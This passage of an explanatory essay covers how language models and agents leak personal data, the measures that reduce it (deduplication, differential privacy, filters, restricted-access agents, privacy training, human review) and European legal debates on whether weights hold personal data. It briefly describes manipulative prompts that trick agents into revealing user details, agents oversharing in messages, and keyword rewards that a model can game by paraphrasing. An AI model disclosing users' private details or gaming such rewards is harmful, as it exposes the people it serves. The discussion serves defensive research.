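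All these searches also favour leaks with a public trace, such as those that anyone can find by looking through public repositories for a tell-tale name like "gitshot-images". Outsiders cannot search private emails and internal reports, where an assistant might tell a landlord too much or include a line that the reader should not have seen. The recipient may not realise that the information was private, and the sender may never reread the message. Benchmarks for office and personal agents mostly test this kind of disclosure, which could be common without appearing in any incident report.

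## What reduces unintended disclosure, and what does each measure cost?

Developers can clean the training data, limit what a model learns from any one record, or try to suppress memorized information after training. With agents, they can also restrict what the agent reads, train it to share less, or have a person approve its messages. Most of these measures have a drawback, usually a less capable model or a message that lacks something the recipient needed.

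### Cleaning the training data

The most direct protection is to keep personal details out of the training data. Software can find details with a recognisable format, such as email addresses, but it is much worse at finding a sentence that says a named neighbour has epilepsy. It is also poor at distinguishing a patient's phone number from a clinic's. Deleting both protects the patient but makes the model less useful to someone looking for the clinic. Borkar and colleagues found that deleting one person's details can also expose another's.

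Removing duplicates is easier because the software doesn't need to know what is private. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, published the first large result. One of their two methods deletes repeated copies of any passage of at least 50 tokens. The other looks for whole documents that are nearly the same, such as travel adverts that differ only in the city. It splits each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates how many runs two documents share:

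J = (runs found in both documents) / (runs found in either document)

The method flags a pair for closer comparison with probability 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. The probability is about 2% when J is 0.6, 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8, so the method flags nearly all close copies and few loosely similar pages.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text and generated 100,000 samples from each without a prompt. When the model was trained on the original data, 1.926% of the generated tokens belonged to passages of 50 or more tokens copied from that data. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced the share to 0.189%, and removing repeated passages reduced it to 0.138%. The models trained on the reduced datasets predicted new text at least as well as the original model, and the datasets were up to 19% smaller, which made training cheaper. The researchers did not measure possible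 drawbacks, such as deleting a repeated credit line but keeping the text it credits.

Deduplication's main weakness for personal data is that it matches only long passages. A name and phone number take far fewer than 50 tokens, so if a hundred pages contain the same number surrounded by different text, neither method will remove it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* explains that deduplication also misses some longer text, because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes has to take shortcuts. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, which they think should never be in training data.

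### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the resulting model. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record blanked out. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

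The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. For example, S could be the set of all models that output a particular woman's phone number when prompted for it. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure.

With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If a record contains a random ten-digit phone number, a model that never trained on that record has a one in ten billion chance of guessing the number. Training on the record can raise this chance to at most 7.4 in ten billion, plus δ, so the number is still practically impossible to extract.

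The same ε gives much weaker protection against a yes-or-no question. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular record was in the training data. After studying the model, they could be up to 88% sure it was (7.4 divided by 8.4, ignoring δ). These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker may learn much less.

To achieve this guarantee, developers change the way they adjust the weights. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes software for the main parts of the process, which works as follows:

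1. Select a batch of training sequences at random.
2. For each sequence separately, calculate its gradient, which describes how the loss on that sequence depends on each weight. Ordinary training needs only the average for the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C, so that an unusual record cannot have more influence than this.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to the total for every weight.
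5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.
6. Keep an account of the privacy lost at each step. The final ε and δ apply to the whole of training.

Google used this procedure to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives σ as about 0.61 and the average batch size as 517,989 sequences. One sequence could shift the total by at most C in any direction, while the noise in that direction was typically about 0.61C. If 10,000 sequences in a batch shifted it the same way, as they might for a rule of grammar, the noise would hardly matter.

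Noise of 0.61 would not hide a push of 1 very well by itself. Much of the remaining protection comes from selecting the sequences in each batch at random. The training data came to about 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so any one sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. Over 100,000 steps, the model would have trained on it about four times, and an outsider would not know when.

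### What VaultGemma gained and lost

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million passages from the model's training data and detected no memorisation, even when it allowed for small differences from the original text. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorised some text.

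The cost was a large loss of ability:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |

Some of the gap may have other causes, because Gemma 3 has a newer design than VaultGemma. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. They also explain that private training takes more computation and works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual.

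Models trained with differential privacy may also produce more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, then used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The Wikipedia articles supported an average of 39.5% of claims from VaultGemma, a differentially private model, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. VaultGemma did no better than an old GPT-2 model that could not have been trained on those articles.

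The researchers link this to the noise, which spreads a model's probability over more possible words. VaultGemma often invents details in place of what it failed to learn, instead of leaving them out. This matters for privacy too, since an invented phone number may belong to someone.

Differential privacy can severely limit what a model learns from a small dataset. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. VaultGemma can learn common facts at ε = 2 only because its dataset is much larger. A hospital with a few thousand records would face a harder choice between privacy and accuracy.

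### When a fact appears in many documents

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one training sequence at a time. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many.

The mathematics shows how quickly the protection weakens. If a fact appears in k sequences, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and δ grows as well. For a random ten-digit phone number and VaultGemma's settings, the guarantee allows these probabilities of a correct guess:

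| Sequences containing the number | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 7 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 | About 6% |
| 12 | No limit |

The guarantee no longer rules out the model reciting a number that appears in twelve sequences, though this will not necessarily happen. Even a single web page could count several times, because Google sampled some documents up to seven times and treated each copy as separate.

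Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested this gap in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They argue that Google's random sample consisted mostly of text that appeared once, which models rarely reproduce anyway. They instead chose about 14,500 passages that appeared at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained on the same mixture of data. With five attempts, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

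The reduction of about 30% is modest, and some of it may be because Gemma 2 2B is twice as large. The researchers also had no matched passages from outside the training data for comparison, so some completions could be good guesses. But in one case VaultGemma produced the second half of a hash, a long string of random-looking characters, which it could hardly have guessed. They also asked it for contact details using common first names, and 2 of 200 answers matched real people, though they accept that this does not prove memorisation.

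A guarantee for each person would be better than one for each sequence. Sinha and McKenna recommend this where developers can clearly match data to users, as they might with messages typed on a phone. Matching is much harder with web pages, because a person's number may be on many pages that other people wrote.

If a hospital fine-tunes an ordinary model with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee covers only the hospital's records. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues point out that this fine-tuning does not erase anything the model had already memorised, so calling the finished model "private" can create a false sense of security.

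### Suppressing a memory after training

Suppose a developer discovers that a finished model recites someone's home address. Training a new model without the address would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is unlearning, which means training the existing model further so that it is less likely to produce the address. In a simple version, the developer reverses the usual training adjustment for the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it, and mixes in normal training on ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities. The model may still lose some ability because the same weights serve many purposes.

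A developer cannot easily confirm that the address has gone. The experiments by Duan and colleagues and by Borkar and colleagues showed that memorised text can be missing from a model's output and then appear after further training on other data. Neither study tested unlearning, but both suggest that a developer should not rely on one check of the output. It would be safer to measure the probability the model gives to the address, and to do so again after any later training.

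An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it, without changing the model's weights. It might block a listed phone number or any long passage that matches the training data. A filter takes little effort to add and update, and a developer can apply it the day a complaint arrives. But it can miss the same information in a different form, such as "555-0142" written in words or a paraphrase of a long passage. Most of the training examples that Barbero and colleagues extracted were reworded, so a filter for matching passages would miss them.

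A broader filter also blocks harmless information. If it blocks every phone number, users can't get a restaurant's number from the system. Blocking only the numbers on a list of private ones avoids this, but someone has to collect those numbers and keep the list secure. Filters also apply only where developers install them, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without one.

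### Giving an agent less to disclose

Most of what agents leak comes from their context, so one remedy is to put less information there. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two models. The first reads the user's task and personal data and selects the details the task requires, without ever seeing the other party's messages. The second conducts the conversation and can access only those details. If the other party needs something more, the agent has to ask the user.

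The researchers tested this on 20 invented users, each with 26 personal details, and eight tasks such as booking a restaurant table. For each task, the other party asked for every detail in turn. These are the results with Gemini Ultra, an early 2024 model:

| Type of question | Agent | Private details leaked | Appropriate questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Ordinary | 11.5% | 91.6% |
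| Plain | With limited access | 3.2% | 83.9% |
| Manipulative | Ordinary | 66.9% | 98.0% |
| Manipulative | With limited access | 6.8% | 90.3% |

One manipulative question included the claim that aliens would attack the Earth unless the agent revealed its user's age. Limited access works well against such tricks because the second model can't reveal information it doesn't have. In both cases, task success fell by about eight percentage points because the first model sometimes withheld a detail that the other party legitimately needed.

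Real mailboxes are messier than a list of 26 labelled details. Even in this test, hiding a user's name did not always conceal it, because an email address can contain it. Limited access also fails when an agent needs information that it should not pass on. The tenant's agent has to see her clinic appointment to avoid booking the plumber for Thursday. A calendar that showed only when she was free would solve this problem, but someone would have to build a restricted view for each kind of data.

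Another approach is to check what the agent is about to send. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* presents PrivacyChecker, which has the model describe each flow of information in terms of contextual integrity and decide whether to allow it. This reduced GPT-4o's leakage on the PrivacyLens benchmark from 33.1% to 8.3%. When OpenAI's o3 worked with real applications, PrivacyChecker cut leakage from 24.3% to 6.7% in tasks with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% in tasks with three.

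### Training agents to judge what to share

An external check has to run every time an agent acts. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained the models themselves to tell appropriate disclosures from inappropriate ones. They used about 590 invented tasks, each with a list of keywords that the message should include and another list that it should not. Lan's later dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), gives the reward as:

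R = (share of required keywords included) − (share of restricted keywords included)

A model that shares everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that shares nothing scores 0 − 0 = 0. Suppose there are four required keywords and three restricted ones for the tenant's message. A message that includes all four required keywords and one restricted keyword, the clinic, scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Leaving out the clinic raises the score to 1, so the model gets the highest score by distinguishing the two kinds of information.

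Training raised the share of Qwen2.5 7B's messages that included everything required and nothing restricted from 29.7% to 48.4% on the researchers' own test. On PrivacyLens, the model's leakage fell from 50.3% to 33.7%, and its helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.99 to 2.08 out of 3. Mistral 7B leaked slightly less when it was only instructed to reason about privacy (28.8%) than after training (31.1%). But the instruction lowered its helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17, while training raised it to 1.84. Llama 3.1 8B did not improve. Before training, it leaked only 18.2% of the time, probably because it did little of what users asked.

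This reward matches words, so if "clinic" is a restricted keyword, a model can write that the tenant is "seeing a doctor" without losing points. Huang and colleagues avoided this by setting the reward to a message's usefulness minus half its leakage score, which depends on what a second model can reconstruct from the message. A paraphrase that revealed the secret therefore lowered the reward. Leakage per reply fell by 31–44 percentage points in models with 8 billion parameters, and usefulness rose by up to 11 points.

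Both methods still rely on language models to define what is private. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 599 people, who compared pairs of messages written by agents in 1,350 invented scenarios. They marked what each message leaked, whether it omitted something necessary, and which message they preferred. In training, a model wrote four versions of a message, and a judge model that could see those human comments compared the versions. Very short messages lost points so that the model could not protect privacy by saying almost nothing.

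The table compares this method with the keyword reward, which the researchers also tried, and with a simple instruction to protect privacy:

| Model | Leaked something private | Omitted something necessary | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, keyword reward | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, human comments | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
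| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, human comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, privacy instruction | 22.8% | 16.5% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5, privacy instruction | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |

Some of the apparent gain in privacy came from withholding information that recipients needed. The keyword reward increased these omissions in both small models. Human comments increased them in Qwen3 but reduced both omissions and unintended disclosures in Nemotron. Even after training, fewer than a third of the small models' messages avoided both problems, so GPT-5.5 without this training remained a much better choice.

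The results also qualify an earlier finding about instructions. *CIMemories*, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), concluded that models told to protect privacy share "everything or nothing". In the newer test, a privacy instruction increased the share of fault-free messages for all six commercial models, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Instructions evidently help capable models, but many leaks remain.

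These percentages do not estimate how often agents leak in real use, because Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which other models had leaked. Judge models did the final scoring, guided by the human comments, but pairs of annotators had agreed on only 78% of leak labels and 76% of omission labels.

### Asking a person to approve

A company could require an employee to approve every message before an agent sends it. This works only if the employee notices when a message contains sensitive information. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested whether people do. The researchers gave each of 300 participants one of six situations, such as replying to a mother's question about work, and asked them to write a draft. The participants then read an agent's draft, which contained sensitive information, and said which draft they preferred. The researchers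 did not mention privacy until afterwards, when they asked how harmful each disclosure was.

Harmful disclosures occurred in 15.7% of cases when people wrote their own messages. The rate would have risen to 38.4% if everyone who preferred the agent's draft had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who thought both drafts were good had also sent the agent's. Many participants apparently judged the agent's draft on its tone or wording and overlooked what it revealed.

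Every agent draft in the study contained a leak, so an agent acting alone would have sent them all. Reviewers caught some, but far too few for approval to be the only safeguard. Reviewers who had been warned about privacy might do better, but the study did not test this.

The wording of an approval request probably matters too. In the screenshot incident, a request to "attach two images" would have looked harmless, whereas "publish two images where anyone can open them" might have made the developer stop. Reviewing also takes time, and someone who approves dozens of harmless messages a day may stop reading them closely. Where a safe tool can replace a risky workaround, as GitHub's image upload now can, using that tool is likely to be more reliable than asking someone to spot the problem.

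### Why no measure covers everything

A hospital might fine-tune a model on old patient records and then use it to read and write letters. Fine-tuning with differential privacy would limit what the model could reveal about any one of those records. It would not protect the patient whose letter the model is reading today, because that letter is in the context and never affected the weights.

Limiting access, by contrast, can stop the hospital's assistant from opening today's letter but does not remove a former patient's address from the weights. Neither measure stops the assistant from finding a phone number on the web or guessing someone's nationality from their name. Human approval could catch a disclosure from any of these sources, but only in messages the reviewer reads, not in logs, stored notes or search queries.

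Mireshghallah and Li treat reproducing training data as only one of five kinds of privacy incident. They recommend collecting less data, keeping more of it on users' devices, and training models to protect privacy. They also call for policy changes that no engineer can make alone.

Combining measures should help, though less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If an automatic check misses 10% of leaks and a reviewer misses half, together they would miss 5%, provided their mistakes were unrelated. But both may overlook the same leaks, such as a mention of a clinic appointment that seems a reasonable explanation for an absence. The reviewer might then catch almost nothing that the check missed.

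There is little evidence on how well these measures work together. Lan's dissertation leaves testing its training method alongside AirGapAgent to future work. Tamber and colleagues combined two measures by giving a privacy instruction to the Nemotron model they had trained with human comments. Leaks fell further, from 28.6% to 17.8%, but omissions rose from 51.2% to 55.5%, and the share of messages with neither fault increased by only about one percentage point.

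## Does a model that can recite personal data count as holding it?

Suppose a model has memorised a woman's phone number and she asks the developer to delete it. The developer can block the number with an output filter, but the filter doesn't change the weights. Whether that is enough depends on whether the weights contain her personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about that.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to see, correct and erase their personal data, and requires organisations to keep that data secure. If the weights contain the woman's number, these duties apply to the model file. Publishing the file would disclose her data, and stealing it could be a data breach even if the thief never ran the model. If the weights don't contain her number, she has rights only over what goes into the system and what comes out, so a working filter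 might be all she can ask for. The law covers the original training data in both cases.

### The argument that a model stores no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, concludes that language models store no personal data. Its main argument rests on tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. A typical model splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely such fragments are to follow one another. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that an IP address or a vehicle identification number can be personal data, because it can lead to a particular person. The fragment "ller" does not lead to a particular person, and in the commissioner's view neither does the fact that it often follows "Mü".

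This argument would also imply that an ordinary text file holds no personal data, since a text file breaks a name into pieces too, with a numerical code for each letter, and no single code identifies anyone. The order of the codes identifies the person, and a model's weights can also preserve an order. In the canary experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the model ranked the one candidate number that appeared in its training data above a billion alternatives. The Hamburg paper is right that nobody can reconstruct a full training set from a model, but the woman is asking about a single record.

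The paper also argues, more persuasively, that extracting personal data from a model takes disproportionate effort. Under the Court's case law, information counts as personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise, and circumventing a developer's safeguards may break German law. Researchers also usually need the training data to check that an output is genuine. But these obstacles vary from model to model, so they can't support a conclusion about all models. Anyone can also check a phone number without the training data by calling it.

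The Hamburg data protection commissioner holds that a company that merely keeps a model on its server has no data protection duties for the model, and that unlawful training by the developer does not make the company's later use unlawful. The commissioner still advises companies to install safeguards against extraction of personal data.

*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a 2026 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that weights encode probabilities, not records that someone could look up, that models rarely recite training text, and that US privacy law generally penalises disclosure or misuse, not the existence of statistical patterns. The health privacy law HIPAA, for example, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their business associates, so it generally doesn't cover the weights of a general-purpose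 model from an unrelated company. The argument is weaker for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' records, because HIPAA binds hospitals and requires them to safeguard those records.

The brief's evidence that models rarely recite training data is also weaker than it looks. Its figure of about 0.1% for GPT-2 assumes that every sample the researchers didn't inspect was free of copied text. Even if the average rate were low, that would not help a person whose personal data a model does recite.

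### The European test

Five months after the Hamburg paper, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose job is to make regulators apply the GDPR consistently, rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it argued that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person no matter how a machine encodes it.

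A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- a query produces the data, whether or not the user intended it

To decide whether a model is anonymous, regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to extract personal data from it, including the cost, the time, the available technology and who has access. A model that only a company's employees can use might therefore count as anonymous where a public one would not. The developer has to supply the evidence, such as how it selected its data, whether it used differential privacy and how well the model resisted known attacks. Passing a test is evidence only about the attacks it covered. A model built to give out personal data, such as one that imitates a particular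 person's voice, can't be anonymous.

The EDPB and the Hamburg commissioner cite the same paragraph of a 2016 judgment on when an IP address identifies someone. The commissioner concludes from it that extracting personal data from a model generally takes too much effort to matter legally, but the EDPB requires regulators to assess this for each model.

They also differ on unlawful training. The EDPB says that if personal data remain in the model, the developer's breach may affect whether later use is lawful, and a company adopting the model should check how the developer trained it. The breach stops mattering for later use only if the developer has made the model truly anonymous.

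The EDPB's approach is the more convincing of the two because it fits the evidence that memorisation varies between models and between records. Its weakness is that it sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a developer can't know in advance what extraction rate would pass.

*Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, focuses on the user's prompt as the means of identifying a person. Under this approach, whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter an identifying prompt in a given application. The same weights could then count as personal data in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only translates manuals.

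### In the weights, but not necessarily a copy

Cooper and colleagues treat memorisation as a property of the weights, and extraction only as evidence of it. Lemley and Cooper (2026) develop the point for lawyers in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. They accept that a model is not a database, but argue that a one-sentence prompt doesn't contain the rest of a novel, so when the model produces the rest, the information must have come from the weights.

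They expect US courts to treat a memorised text as a legal copy inside the model only where extracting it is straightforward. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* would qualify in Llama 3.1 70B, which can produce nearly the whole book from a short opening. A passage that takes a thousand attempts probably would not. The other 999 outputs were not stored ready-made in the weights, so it is odd to say that the thousandth was. If being able to produce a text were enough to count as containing it, Microsoft Word would contain every book that anyone could type with it.

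Lemley and Cooper acknowledge a good reply to this, which is that the model does treat the memorised passage differently. It may give that passage a probability of one in 1,000 and each of the other outputs a probability of one in 100 million. They call their conclusion tentative. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though he had no such clients when the article appeared.

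### Two copyright rulings

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich both considered in copyright cases what a model's weights contain. The rulings apply to personal data only by analogy, because copyright protects creative expression, while data protection law covers any information about an identifiable person. For example, a person's phone number is personal data but has no copyright protection, and a model can reveal someone's diagnosis without repeating the wording of its source.

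In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters, according to the translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), and saw no need to establish exactly how memorisation works. OpenAI's models held the lyrics only as probabilities spread over many parameters, but according to another firm, CMS, this didn't matter to the court because the model could still output them recognisably. The court also noted that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%", as quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

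The court therefore found reproduction of the lyrics in the model itself as well as in its answers (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). According to Hogan Lovells, it ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Such an order can follow when a court finds protected content in a model's weights, since blocking the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers would not remove them from a server. Lemley and Cooper note that the ruling is under appeal.

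The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the UK High Court. Getty dropped its main claim, about training, for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK, but still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The court rejected this argument because, on the evidence, the model's weights had never contained or stored Getty's pictures, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes the judge's reasoning that exposing a model to copies during training does not make the model a copy.

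These decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence of ChatGPT reproducing lyrics. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* reports that Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion contained its pictures, and instead argued that an "infringing copy" need not contain a copy. Getty received permission to appeal on this point in December 2025 (Tobitt, 2025), and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). The appeal may therefore leave open whether a model's weights can contain a copy.

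### A number that appears once in ten million tries

Suppose a model, given a woman's name, produces her ten-digit phone number once in ten million tries. A random guess would be right once in ten billion tries, so the model does a thousand times better than chance. If it does no better than chance on comparable numbers from outside its training data, Cooper and colleagues would have grounds to say it has memorised hers. But they would not call the number extractable by random sampling, because it has only about a 1% chance of appearing within 100,000 tries.

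A determined searcher would need about 30 million tries to be 95% sure of producing the number at least once. The Hamburg commissioner mentions a study in which 25 million queries cost $200, and at that price the search would cost about $240. The commissioner objects that the study's figure leaves out expertise, working time and checking the results. The objection is fair here, since the searcher would have millions of different numbers and could not call them all.

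However, the odds depend on how the model picks its digits. If it writes one digit at a time and gives each correct digit a probability of 20%, the probability of the whole number is:

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million

If the other nine digits share the remaining 80% equally, each has a probability of about 9%, so the correct digit is the most probable at every step. With greedy decoding, the model would output the woman's number on the first attempt, and one phone call would confirm it. But if a wrong digit is more probable at any step, only random sampling can produce the number.

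Applied to this example, the positions would probably give these answers:

| Position | Greedy decoding produces the number | Only random sampling produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg commissioner | Not in the model, though the output is covered | Not in the model, though the output is covered |
| ICLE | Relevant only once disclosed | Relevant only once disclosed |
| EDPB | Personal data, if users can choose greedy decoding | Possibly anonymous, if the developer has good evidence |
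| Cooper and colleagues | Memorised and extractable | Memorised but not extractable |

A threshold based on probability alone is arbitrary. Under random sampling, the woman's number would fall outside the law if the limit were one in a million, but inside it if the limit were one in a billion. With no limit, a random number generator would count as holding everybody's phone number. Comparing the model with chance avoids that absurd result, but it could impose duties over traces that nobody can use.

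A threshold based on effort reflects the actual risk more closely, but it makes a model's legal status unstable. A better extraction method could turn an anonymous model into one that contains personal data without any change to its weights, and a developer that had published those weights could not recall them. Differential privacy provides a more stable basis because its limit does not depend on the method of attack. VaultGemma's guarantee keeps the chance of extracting a random ten-digit number below one in ten million if the number appeared in one training sequence, but not if it appeared in seven.

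### Guidance from 2026

Every prompt sets off a calculation that involves the model's weights, including any that encode memorised data. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, asked for views on whether that calculation processes personal data even when the answer mentions nobody, in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). If it does, answering a request for a cake recipe could count as processing the woman's phone number.

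*Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) presented the results for the BfDI in January. A sixth of the 30 respondents argued that language models are never anonymous, a sixth that they always are, and two-thirds that it depends on the risk. Respondents also disagreed about the risk of extraction, which 37% described as real or high and 27% as low. More than half of the submissions came from business, so these shares reflect the opinions of interested parties.

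There was more agreement about how to handle deletion requests. About three-quarters favoured measures around the model, such as filters, and Bortnikov and Gosten report that it is hardly possible to delete data reliably from inside a model. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026), a law firm's summary of the BfDI's guide to AI, makes a similar point. This difficulty is a good reason to think carefully about remedies, but it doesn't affect whether the model contains the information. The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, has proposed that legislators consider specific rules for memorised data.

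The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on whether a model's weights can contain personal data. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 one of the court's advisers suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's responses infringe copyright, but that case concerns what a model outputs.

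## Who is responsible for a disclosure that nobody intended?

When a chatbot gives out a private phone number, someone may be held responsible whether or not the law treats the number as stored in the model's weights. Usually several parties contributed. A developer trained the model, a deployer built it into a product or gave it to staff, and a user made the request. None of them intended the disclosure, but they may still be to blame on other grounds.

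### Intending, foreseeing and failing to foresee

People intend a result if they act in order to bring it about. They foresee a result if they know it will or may follow from what they do, even though it is not their aim. They negligently fail to foresee it if they overlook a risk that a reasonably careful person in their position would have noticed.

A clerk who posts a customer's bill online to embarrass her intends the disclosure. OpenAI foresees some disclosures, as its public warnings show. A company may be negligent if it lets coding agents create public web pages without considering that they might put customer records there.

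Foreseeing a harm does not always make someone blameworthy. A hospital knows that a few of its letters will go to old addresses, and it still posts them because patients need their results. It would deserve blame if it ignored a cheap way to keep the addresses up to date. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which:

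B < P × L

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a chatbot answers 50 million requests for phone numbers a year and gives out a private person's number in one answer in 100,000. If each of the 500 people affected suffers harm worth €200, the expected loss is €100,000 a year. A company that refused to spend €20,000 a year on a check that would prevent most of these errors would be negligent, but it could reasonably decline one that cost €500,000 a year. These figures are invented, and fear and harassment are hard to price. Still, the company can be at fault without knowing which 500 people it will harm.

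### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. He thought the maker of a machine that keeps learning from its surroundings can't predict its behaviour even in principle, so it would be unjust to hold the maker or the operator responsible. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

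Language models fit this description only partly. No programmer wrote the behaviour that leads to a disclosure, and the same request can cause a leak on one run and not on the next. But the weights normally stay fixed in use, so a developer can test the same model it releases.

The main reply to Matthias is that responsibility requires less foresight than he asks for. A dog owner who knows that the dog bites can't predict which visitor it will bite, but is still answerable for leaving the gate open. Developers and deployers are in a similar position once they know that models recite training data and that agents disclose more than they should. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the technology ethicist Deborah Johnson argued that complex machines don't inevitably create a responsibility gap, because people choose how to design them and can agree in advance who will answer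 for them.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, takes a similar view of agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It accepts that nobody can anticipate an agent's output without strict control over its information, tools and memory, but it attributes the problem to poor control of particular systems, not to the nature of the technology. This is somewhat optimistic, since the repeated runs by Guo and colleagues varied even when the software stayed the same. Better control can reduce this variation and limit what an agent can disclose, but a deployer must still manage a risk it can't eliminate.

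Part of the responsibility gap that Matthias described remains. Until Fairoze and colleagues published their results in 2026, a developer could hardly have known that a model's answers to unrelated questions might carry traces of a secret number. Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on customer support conversations can make it worse at protecting privacy, which a company would have had little reason to expect. Anyone harmed by such an effect before it was discovered may have nobody to blame. Once the results are public, developers can no longer claim that they couldn't have known, so this gap tends to close as research advances.

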